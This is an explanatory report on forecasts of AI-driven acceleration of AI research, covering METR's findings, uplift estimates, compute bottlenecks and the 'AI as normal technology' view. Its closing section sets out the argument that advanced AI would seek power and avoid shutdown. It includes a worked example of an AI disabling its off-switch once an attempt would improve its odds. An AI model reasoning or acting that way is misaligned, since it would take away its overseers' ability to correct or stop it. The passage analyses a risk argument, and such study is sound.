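|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's judgement keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's research tasks keep shifting to AI at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
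| Uplift per index point | Each extra point of ability adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | AI research can accelerate through software alone | During 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Self-reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

"Research taste" is the ability to judge which experiments are worth running and what to make of the results. Lifland and colleagues extend AI's recent improvement in research taste in a straight line until it reaches the level a SAR would need. They get the earlier or later month depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the model's settings. This method assumes no further acceleration, so even a forecaster who thinks AI research will never speed itself up has to explain why the present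 pace won't produce a SAR by late 2027.

The automation method uses Anthropic's published graph of how much of the company's research work AI does, and how independently. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes such figures as a way for the public to follow what happens inside AI companies. Mowshowitz quotes a similar extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Anthropic's Claude models lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

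The uplift method is easiest to follow in a simpler version from August, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used to forecast an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. That is an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

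months to go = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. These give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, with an Automated Coder arriving in May 2028. If the true present uplift were only 1.2, the wait would grow to 33 months, until May 2029. Keeping the uplift at 2 but doubling the doubling time to 10 months would push the date to early 2030. So showing that AI helps researchers less than they think would delay the forecast by only about a year, unless the help is also growing more slowly than it seems.

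For the last method, the group ran its full model with many settings and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In the median surviving run, a SAR arrives in February 2027. The date moves later if the runs must also show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower growth than most of the surviving runs show.

Five of the six methods point to 2027, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they are not independent. Nearly all rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report about themselves. If these inputs are too high, several methods fail together. Davidson's toy model also assumes that a software-only explosion is possible, which is much of what bearish forecasters deny. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but they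 think such errors are very unlikely to overturn the broad conclusions.

### What an intelligence explosion would require

A SAR in 2027 would not by itself mean an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the two. He is a researcher at Forethought, an organization that studies the consequences of advanced AI. He divides the feedback loop into three stages:

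1. Better AI supplies more research labour.
2. More research labour produces more total research effort, to the extent that there is enough computing power to test the new ideas.
3. More research effort produces better AI.

The key question is whether this loop can accelerate with a fixed amount of computing power. If it needs ever more chips to do so, its speed depends on how fast people can build factories and power stations.

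Suppose AI already does all the research. Suppose also that each doubling of software efficiency, meaning how much ability a company gets from a given amount of computing power, multiplies research effort by *e* and makes the next doubling *d* times harder, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The next doubling then takes *d/e* times as long as the last, so progress accelerates if *e* is greater than *d*.

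Suppose a doubling quadruples the useful labour, which doubles the effort if computing power stays the same, and each doubling is 1.5 times as hard as the one before. Then *d/e* is 0.75, and successive doublings might take eight, six and four and a half months. If each doubling is instead three times as hard as the one before, they might take eight, twelve and eighteen months. AI would still be improving itself in the second case, but more and more slowly.

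Davidson thinks METR's findings somewhat strengthen the case for every stage. The link from better AI to more labour looks much stronger than he had believed, because labour grew a great deal while the index rose by about two years' worth of ordinary progress. He is less persuaded by the evidence that more labour can speed up research without more computing power. On the last stage, METR thought that something besides AI also helped progress in late 2025. If progress had simply become easier, a given amount of effort now produces more improvement.

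Someone who accepts that progress has doubled but denies that AI did much of the work has to explain the doubling some other way. If research effort is more productive than people thought, that would also make the feedback loop stronger. Davidson allows one explanation that avoids this, which is that hiring or the computing power for experiments also grew faster than before. He concludes that an intelligence explosion "could still go either way" and says he is less bullish than the AI Futures Project. Even without an explosion, he expects AI progress to become much faster once AI automates the research. In the first version of his essay, six days earlier, he estimated that it would be two to three times as fast.

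### Computing power as a bottleneck

Researchers need computing power to find out which ideas work, and a million brilliant ideas are of little use in a queue for the same chips. A simple formula shows how severe this could be. Let *C* be the computing power available for experiments and *L* the research labour, each set to 1 at the start. Then

effort = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/L)

If *C* stays at 1 and labour increases tenfold, effort is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Unlimited labour would bring it only to 2.

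Other formulas are kinder to labour. Greenblatt's model, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses, makes software progress proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45. It has no ceiling. The two give very different futures for the same growth in labour:

| Labour, with computing power fixed | Effort with the ceiling | Effort in Greenblatt's model |
|---|---|---|
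| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 times | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 12.6 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

With any ceiling, the loop must eventually stall, because extra labour ends up adding almost nothing while new ideas keep getting harder to find. How much the world changes before then depends on how high the ceiling is. A ceiling of 2 would prevent any real explosion, while with a ceiling of 50, limited computing power would stop the explosion only after the world had changed beyond recognition.

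Davidson thinks METR's data count against the most extreme bottleneck view, that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. He first wrote that the data rule out strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. The later wording is more cautious and probably wiser, given how much Anthropic removed. He does not think the data count against the moderate views he finds more plausible, in which computing power would cap progress at several times today's pace.

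Overall progress comes partly from bigger training runs, whose growth has not sped up, so better software has to supply all of the acceleration. Cotra estimates that software progress must go about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. The first formula has a ceiling of 2, so reaching even the bottom of her range would take unlimited labour. That ceiling is therefore too low if METR is right about AI's share and Anthropic's experimental computing power grew only at its usual rate. But changing the formula's weights to 0.2 for computing power and 0.8 for labour raises the ceiling to 5. Ten times the labour then gives 3.6 times the effort, which is more than Cotra's estimate requires. Nothing that METR published rules out a ceiling of 5.

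Davidson also suggests that some algorithms may prove useful only in very large models, in which case researchers could not discover them without ever larger training runs. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Davidson treats this as weak evidence, because METR was not confident and Anthropic removed its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

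### Whether more experiments explain the speed-up

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but later changed his mind. His most important objection is that, although METR ruled out faster growth in *training* computing power as the cause of the acceleration, it did not rule out faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments.

Tadepalli thinks it would be crazy for Anthropic not to have increased its computing power for experiments. When AI helps researchers produce ideas and code faster, the sensible response is to give them more chips to test their work. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even without any help from AI.

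His later post estimates AI's share. If AI makes research labour *K* times as productive, and the company increases experimental computing power *K* times to match, then under Greenblatt's exponents labour accounts for 55% of the gain and computing power for 45%. Tadepalli applies that split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. This reduces AI's own share to 44% and assigns 36% to computing power, with the remaining 20% due to everything else. Using 44% in the earlier calculation reduces the speed-up from AI from 1.7 to about 1.4.

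Tadepalli admits that the calculation assumes a constant price for extra computing power, which is probably false because Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them away from training and paying customers. If the price rises steeply, Anthropic would have added less computing power and AI deserves more of the credit. But he calculates that for this to bring AI's share back to 80%, the price would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of computing power. AI's share could also be 80% if Anthropic was slow to move its chips. Anthropic would then have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year, and he would be shocked if a leading AI company were so slow. The interviews also fit his account. One Anthropic researcher told METR they were "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on code.

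Tadepalli himself offers the best defense of METR. METR may have credited AI with the extra experiments because Anthropic would have had little reason to run them if AI had not made its researchers so productive. That method is reasonable for estimating how much slower Anthropic would be without AI. It is much less useful for predicting an intelligence explosion, which depends on what AI can do when the supply of chips does not grow to match. A company can move only a limited number of chips from serving customers to running experiments.

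In the formula with a ceiling of 2, tripling labour while doubling experimental computing power gives 2.4 times the effort, well within Cotra's range. So even a severe bottleneck could be consistent with METR's findings if Anthropic ran many more experiments. Figures for its experimental computing power over the past two years would do much to settle the argument, but they are not public.

### How much faster researchers work

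Cotra argues that if experiments do not explain most of the acceleration, AI must be helping researchers enormously. She assumes that labour and experimental computing power matter about equally, so labour must rise with the square of the speed of software progress. Going two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour. Several months of fast progress have also used up easy ideas sooner than usual, so the required increase in labour may now be about tenfold. She stresses that this number is very uncertain.

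Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. This is different from having ten times as many staff, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* precisely defines this kind of uplift. AI provides a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" if the company would be equally happy to have no AI but have technical employees who got through four hours of work in every hour. In April Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was helping that much.

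Estimates of the uplift are spread so widely that it is hard to believe they describe the same thing, and to some extent they don't:

| Estimate | Date | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| METR study of coding | February 2026 | 1.04 to 1.2 times |
| Anthropic staff survey | April 2026 | 4 times |
| Greenblatt, for all AI research labour | By August 2026 | 1.7 times |
| Informal polls of Anthropic staff | October 2026 | Up to 12 times |
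| Cotra, needed to double overall progress | November 2026 | About 10 times |
| Tadepalli, from OpenAI's survey | November 2026 | About 1.3 times |

METR believes its own study underestimated how much AI speeds up work, because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part and risk working without it. Output figures are also unreliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

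The figure of 12 comes from emoji polls on Slack in which Anthropic staff reported how much the latest model sped up their work. Cotra finds it striking that this is so close to the tenfold uplift she calculated. Tadepalli thinks neither number is believable. He says even a figure of 7, which he had used in his own explainer, would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental computing power, to giving up its best AI models.

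These percentages follow from ordinary assumptions. If a team's useful labour grows with the square root of its size, making everyone seven times as fast has the same effect as having 49 times as many people. Losing 98% of the researchers would cancel out the speedup. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would not agree if he put the choice to them in those terms.

OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power or headcount they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli reports that the median answer was 30% of computing power or 40% of headcount. Under the same assumptions, either answer implies an uplift of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be slightly higher.

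The OpenAI survey compares new models with GPT-5.2 rather than with having no AI, so it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. But GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, close to the start of the faster period that METR measured, so it is a fairly good baseline for explaining what changed since then. The more serious problem is that OpenAI's researchers cannot tell us how useful Anthropic's unreleased models are to Anthropic.

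Surveys are weak evidence. In May METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the survey of Anthropic's staff showed little about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately. That should lower confidence in OpenAI's survey and the Slack polls too. Still, asking researchers what they would give up seems better than asking them to estimate a speedup multiple. Tadepalli, for example, wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a working week without AI, but he knows that this fivefold speedup does not extend to the rest of his job.

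Alarmed forecasters reply that even inflated answers can reveal a trend. Lifland and colleagues noted in August that reported coding uplift at Anthropic had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If people exaggerate by about the same amount every time, the growth is real even though the reported level is too high. After allowing for an unusually good model at the end of the period, the forecasters estimated a doubling time of about three and a half months. This is a fair point about dates, and it is why Tadepalli's objection to the Slack polls pushes back the forecast date for a SAR by less than one might expect.

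Tadepalli's two explanations can be combined. Doubling experimental computing power relative to trend speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24, and the uplift from OpenAI's survey speeds it up by about 1.11, which multiply to about 1.4. This matches METR's estimate when it included models from every developer, but is well below the 1.9 for Anthropic alone. Researchers' productivity need not have risen dramatically if the lower estimate is right. But if Anthropic's progress really has nearly doubled, the sceptical account leaves much of the speedup unexplained, and AI is the obvious candidate for the rest.

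### DeepMind's recovery and the case against an imminent explosion

Tadepalli takes Google DeepMind's recent record as evidence that AI's help with research does not yet decide which company leads. If it did, the company with the best internal models should pull steadily ahead of the others. Six months before he wrote, DeepMind's public Gemini models were far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and he no longer expected the company to compete. By November, however, its new Gemini models were doing very well on benchmarks, though its published figures on automated research looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic.

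An alarmed forecaster can answer that public models are a poor guide. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argues that the acceleration is visible only if one counts the companies' unreleased models. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind is probably still behind internally. DeepMind may also have caught up with the help of Google's vast computing resources, which would support Tadepalli's view that computing power still matters a great deal. Overall, its recovery looks like modest evidence against a runaway lead, but not much evidence about whether AI is speeding up the whole industry.

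Ramez Naam had argued against an imminent intelligence explosion before METR's findings came out. In September, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), which the economics writer Noah Smith published on his blog, set out a sceptic's view of recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI makes better AI. Smith's own *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes the event that most discussions of AI safety focus on, in which AI becomes "godlike nearly instantaneously" after reaching some level of ability.

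METR's findings do not show that an explosion is under way. A doubling of pace is large, but it could be a step up to a new steady speed, as when a company buys better tools. In an explosion, the pace would keep rising, and a year of data with a single change of slope is not enough to distinguish the two. In Naam's November comparison, AI agents did far worse on researchers' real tasks than on tests, which is another reason to doubt that companies will soon be able to leave research to them.

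The AI Futures Project does not expect anything instantaneous either. In August its forecasters changed their model to reflect that a company must train a new AI before it can benefit from better software, and this made very fast takeoffs less likely. They do think the speed-up is growing, and in one calculation they assume it rose from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November. The poor performance of agents working alone does not contradict METR, because AI can save researchers a lot of time while people still choose the experiments and fix the mistakes.

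In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) accepts much of the sceptical case but remains alarmed about timing. He thinks it totally wrong to conclude that a system such as GPT-6 can automate all white-collar jobs, yet he still expects superintelligence by 2030. To change his mind about that date, a sceptic would have to show that the research itself will stall.

### From AI research to everything else

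Tadepalli's remaining objection is that METR did not test whether an AI that is superhuman at AI research could quickly produce a TED-AI, one that beats top experts at virtually everything. METR measured how fast Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks and estimated how much AI contributed, so the objection would stand even if METR were right in every detail. People with long timelines often accept that AI will automate AI research and expect the difficulty to come afterwards. Many other fields need data from outside the company, which may be slow to collect.

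AI research, like mathematics, offers quick feedback, because a company can test whether a change improves its model and then try again. A system could become superb at work with quick feedback and remain ordinary at other work.

Mowshowitz argues, as those who are alarmed usually do, that a SAR would build better AI and so lead quickly to a TED-AI. The argument is strong because learning from scarce or slow feedback is itself a problem in AI research, and a superhuman researcher would be well placed to work on it. Learning from little data is possible, since people can become experts in law or management from far less data than AI models now use. But this does not show how many experiments an AI company would have to run, or how much new data it would have to gather, before its models could do the same.

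The AI Futures Project's probabilities leave rather little time between a SAR and a TED-AI. Any TED-AI would also be superhuman at AI research, so if one of the project's forecasters gives a SAR in 2027 a 70% chance and a TED-AI before 2028 a 50% chance, that implies about a 70% chance (0.5 ÷ 0.7) that a SAR arriving in 2027 is followed by a TED-AI by the end of that year. Tadepalli finds a bottleneck at this point plausible, though he says he hasn't thought about it nearly enough to join the debate. METR's evidence does little to support either view, because it concerns tasks with clear answers.

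## How fast AI changes the economy once it exists

An AI that could do all office work would still take time to change most offices. Someone would first have to turn it into products, and people would have to learn to use them and reorganize their work around them. Some skeptical forecasters base their case on how long this takes, so they can accept fast progress in AI research and still expect the world to change slowly.

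### The four stages

The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because a new ability has no effect until people use it for something. They divide the process into stages, which Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference keynote, applied to software engineering:

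| Stage | In software engineering | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Models get better at writing code | Unsolved research problems |
| Products | Companies build coding agents on top of the models | Making an ability reliable enough to depend on |
| Early adoption | Programmers find out which ways of using agents work | How fast people learn and change their habits |
| Adaptation | Firms, jobs and laws change to suit the new tool | Coordination between many people, and institutions that resist reform |

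Narayanan thinks that adaptation takes decades and has not really begun, even in software. His main precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced their steam engines with electric power and changed nothing else, which did not work. The gains came when they realized that electricity could carry power to any spot in the building, which let them arrange the factory around an assembly line. It took 40 years to work this out and to change training, hiring and labour law to match.

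Poor reliability is the main limit on AI products. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. Most tests give the same score to an agent that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks and to one that succeeds 70% of the time but can fail unpredictably at any task. A company can safely hand the first agent the tasks it always completes, but somebody has to check all of the second agent's work.

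The stages also overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI itself will require much more product-building and adoption first, according to a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship. Their view is therefore partly a forecast of when AGI will arrive, not only of what happens afterwards.

They also deny that AGI would be a milestone with immediate effects. In the keynote, Narayanan said that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. He treats self-improvement, humanlike thinking, economic usefulness and superintelligence as separate kinds of progress, none of which guarantees another. A superintelligence would not guarantee a cure for cancer, for example, because the hard part of developing a treatment is the clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients.

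The strength of this argument depends on the definition of AGI. The LEAP survey treats a system as AGI only if it is on sale at an acceptable price. Such a system would already have passed the first two stages, so it would affect the economy much sooner than an AGI that existed only in a lab.

### What "normal" does not mean

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) says that AI is normal in the way electricity is, with profound and hard-to-predict social effects, though many readers took "normal" to mean unimpressive. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AI to stop improving. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged when GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, since their forecast of slow change assumes that AI may keep improving rapidly. By the same reasoning, the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 do not count against their forecast.

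Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about what happens once AI can do AI research. In that scenario, automated research leads to superintelligence. They think the important obstacles lie outside the AI system, where a better design cannot remove them. When the scenario's team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be pretty much like 2025.

They doubt that a compromise between the two views would be coherent, and say that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be completely wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that self-improvement is not a crux for them, because if it would make their thesis less likely, evidence about it matters to their argument.

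The guide also says that a reader could accept either their economic argument or their safety argument without the other. So slow adoption doesn't by itself make a takeover unlikely.

### Narayanan's note on Anthropic's chart

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published an automation chart that forecasters have since extrapolated to 2027. It rates tasks from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI works alone. At level 4, AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company classed about a quarter of its research and development as led by Claude.

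*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude investigated how staff did them and graded the level of automation. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration between Claude and people, and none of it was at level 5. An AI may be a poor judge of how much AI contributes, so the rise is probably better evidence than the 26% figure itself.

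Four days later Narayanan posted a note on Substack arguing that the chart does not show an intelligence explosion to be anywhere close. He set out a chain of six things that people tend to confuse: delegating a task, automating it, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. His note and keynote give reasons why each could happen without the next:

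1. A person who delegates a task may still have to supervise the AI and fix its mistakes. The task is automated only when nobody needs to.
2. Automating every task would still leave the work that comes between tasks. Narayanan expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify. What remains for people is hard to formalize but essential.
3. An automated process can produce more without producing more progress. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, a pattern he calls the "production-progress paradox". AI could make it worse, because researchers who all use similar models end up with similar ideas.
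4. Progress can speed up while people remain in charge of it. Recursive self-improvement requires AI to build its own successor, and even level 5 on Anthropic's scale seems to mean only that AI does individual tasks alone.
5. Self-improvement could be quite modest. A system that tries thousands of small changes to its own design and keeps the ones that work would qualify, but researchers have had programs that do this for years. Replacing the whole world's AI researchers would be far more significant, and the outside obstacles would remain even then.

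The distinctions are sound, but the items on the list don't have to happen in order. Six weeks after the note, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If METR is right that AI caused most of this, progress sped up while Claude led only about a quarter of the work and did none of it alone. So AI may greatly speed up AI companies' work before they automate the whole process. Narayanan could reply that a rising index of test scores is not the same as real progress, which he thinks becomes clear only in retrospect.

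Narayanan also wants people to remain a bottleneck, because this keeps them in control. He wants governments to regulate fully closed loops of self-improvement, and he welcomes OpenAI's statement that nobody should pursue them "unless and until it can be done safely". But if people remain in the loop partly because companies choose to keep them there, his forecast depends on companies continuing to do so.

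### Software engineers after AI wrote the code

Narayanan's best evidence is that companies still employ software engineers, even though AI now writes most of the code at many of them. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, explain this by dividing the job into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that the team can answer for. AI speeds up the building. A formula known as Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole job. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, then

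overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Narayanan thinks building was perhaps a third of the work. Making it eight times as fast would speed up the whole job by a factor of about 1.4, and making it instant would raise this only to 1.5. Similarly, in a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases of finished software. In the part of the study on mobile apps, people did not use the resulting apps any more than before.

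Narayanan and Kapoor cite economists at the Federal Reserve who found that programmer employment was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If that lasted for five years, there would be about 14% fewer programming jobs than without AI. The study doesn't count self-employment, which may make up for some of the difference.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about layoffs are better supported. New York State requires companies to disclose whether automation contributed to a mass layoff, and by late May 2026 companies had reported this for only 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. Companies may be under-reporting, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI's effects, and 2% had made them because of AI they had put to use.

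Employment is a poor measure of what AI can do. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reduces the debate about AI and jobs to two questions: when AI will do many work tasks reliably, and how strongly the economy will create new jobs. If software becomes cheap and people want far more of it, employment can stay steady even when AI does nearly all the work people used to do.

The main doubt is whether people will still do the deciding and delivering. The developer Simon Willison finds that AI already helps him with both, although he thinks the value he adds still depends on how deeply he understands the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that once AI can make a decision, everyone can have it made cheaply, so the valuable decisions move to a higher level. This has been true so far, but it would stop being true if AI also became better than people at the higher-level decisions, as TED-AI would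 be by definition.

The example also applies less well to AI research. An engineer at a bank has to satisfy customers, auditors and the law, while an AI company's internal experiments face few such demands and the company can decide how much checking is enough. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review of code as the new constraint inside Anthropic, but the company could relax that constraint much faster than a bank could.

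### Productivity, revenue and investment

If AI were already transforming the whole economy, it should show up in output per hour of work. The first official estimate, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was that US output per hour outside farming had risen 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. In December the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised this to 2.4%, which is still ordinary:

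| Period | Growth in US output per hour, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since the end of 2019 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 4.9% |

The last figure is the highest since 2020, but single quarters are noisy, and this one was first estimated at 3.6%. Over the year, output per hour rose 5.0% at nonfinancial corporations but fell 0.1% in manufacturing.

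These figures rule out an economy-wide transformation up to September 2026. They can't show that AI has had no effect, because nobody knows what growth would have been without it, and an extra half a percentage point a year would be easy to miss. People were using AI fairly little when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay. According to Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If people got twice as much done in those hours, total output per hour would rise by 0.5% to 3.5%, spread over however many years adoption took. Those numbers date from 2024, and use has surely grown since.

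AI companies' revenue looks far more dramatic. Blockworks' *Friday Charts* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were already among the fastest-growing companies in history in 2025, and grew even faster in 2026. It guesses that the arrival of AI agents caused a one-time acceleration, but allows that the agents may instead be getting steadily more useful.

Revenue is evidence that customers find AI worth paying for, or at least worth trying, but it doesn't measure how much more they produce. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that faster law firms may just litigate harder against each other. Revenue of $50 billion a year at one AI company would equal less than 0.2% of US output, so revenue could grow very fast for some time before it showed up in national statistics.

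Investment in AI reflects what investors expect it to do. It also complicates the productivity figures, because building data centres counts as output whether or not anybody benefits from them later. Higher output was the main reason for the upward revision to third-quarter productivity, and some of that output may have come from people building AI rather than using it.

Economists who study growth tend to doubt the most dramatic forecasts. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) describes an essay in which Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss predictions of double-digit growth within the next decade. They calculate that becoming ten times richer in 15 years would require growth of 16.6% a year. At 2.4% a year, it would take about 97 years. Moll lists five conditions that would all have to be met for growth to explode, including automation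 spreading through the economy far faster than it has before.

### Whether the obstacles apply to AI itself

Alarmed forecasters can accept most of this and still say that it concerns the wrong part of the economy. An intelligence explosion would begin in the research departments of a few companies, which are building AI for their own use, so they don't have to sell it or wait for anyone else to reorganize. At Anthropic, the share of work that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, while the factories took 40 years. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year.

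This reply seems right about AI research, so slow adoption elsewhere is no reason to expect a slow intelligence explosion unless, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, AI companies need experience from the rest of the economy to make their models generally capable. But even if the alarmed forecasters are right, a superintelligence in a lab would not yet have changed the economy. Whether it could gain power from there is a separate question.

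Alarmed forecasters can also argue that a sufficiently capable AI would remove the obstacles to its own use. Electrification was slow in large part because nobody knew how to design a good electric factory. An AI better than the best engineers might design one in an afternoon. It could also write the software to connect itself to a company's old systems and teach the staff to use it. New companies, with no old habits to change, could build themselves around AI and take customers from companies that were slow to adopt it.

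An example in Narayanan and Kapoor's own guide supports this. As evidence that people adopt new abilities slowly, they report that almost a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. But they also say that use of these models increased dramatically with GPT-5, which chose the right model automatically, so improving the product removed an obstacle that had lasted about a year.

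Other obstacles have little to do with a lack of intelligence. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though everyone involved knows that this is enormously costly. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years has to run for five years. A superintelligence might need fewer trials or persuade regulators to accept other evidence, but people would still have to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor add that societies can deliberately keep such limits through liability law and regulation. Very capable AI would therefore probably change unregulated office work quickly, and medicine and construction much more slowly.

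### What evidence would separate the two views

Both sides expect ordinary productivity figures at this point, so such figures can't settle the disagreement. If an intelligence explosion starts inside a few companies, national statistics might look normal until shortly before the economy is transformed. Several years of growth at 4% or 5% would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, but continued growth at 2% would be weak evidence about what was happening in the labs.

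Anthropic's chart is a better test. Narayanan predicts no sudden change in how fast things happen as the level 4 line approaches 100%. Alarmed forecasters expect progress to accelerate as people do less of the work. If the line keeps rising at its recent rate, these predictions can be tested in 2027. As with METR's findings, outsiders will also need to know how much computing power Anthropic used for experiments.

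Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose metrics for how far AI research and development has been automated, because most existing data come from tests of ability that may not reflect real automation. They would also track whether automation speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, and whether people can still oversee the work. For now, such evidence depends on what companies choose to release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues in *When AI Builds AI* that more transparency would help, and warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance.

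AI's effect on the economy as a whole depends less on how many people have tried it than on how many hours they spend using it and whether finished products increase along with lines of code. According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, Narayanan said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. In July 2026 he still thought that an agent could be general-purpose, fully automated or suitable for high-stakes work, but that nobody could yet build one that was all three.

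## Whether advanced AI would seek control

Alarmed forecasters think that very capable AI, whenever it arrives, would probably try to take control from people, even if nobody had asked it to.

### Why most goals might favour power

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit behind Yudkowsky and Soares's work, has made this argument for longer than almost anyone. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, expect superintelligence to pursue goals, expect those goals to be the wrong ones, and conclude that building it would be lethally dangerous. The argument needs three premises:

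1. Very capable AI will pursue goals, in the sense that its behaviour will steer towards particular outcomes. Companies want this, because an AI that can work out how to reach an outcome saves them from planning every step.
2. Whatever the goal, an AI is more likely to reach it with more money, computing power and influence, and less likely to reach it if people switch it off. Nearly any goal therefore gives it a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Researchers call this claim instrumental convergence.
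3. Training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intended.

Even goals that sound harmless can conflict. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) sets out the argument for alarm before criticizing it, and gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two people would still compete for energy if there were too little for both projects.

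An AI could have a reason to seek power but a stronger reason not to. Suppose an AI cares only about its goal, and there is a 10% chance that people will switch it off before it reaches that goal. Otherwise it will succeed. It could try to disable the switch, but if the attempt failed, people would certainly switch it off. If such attempts work 80% of the time, trying would lower its chance of success from 90% to 80%, so it would leave the switch alone. If they work 95% of the time, it would try. The same AI could therefore behave well until it was strong enough for an attempt to improve its odds, which is why alarmed forecasters are not much reassured by AI that obeys today.

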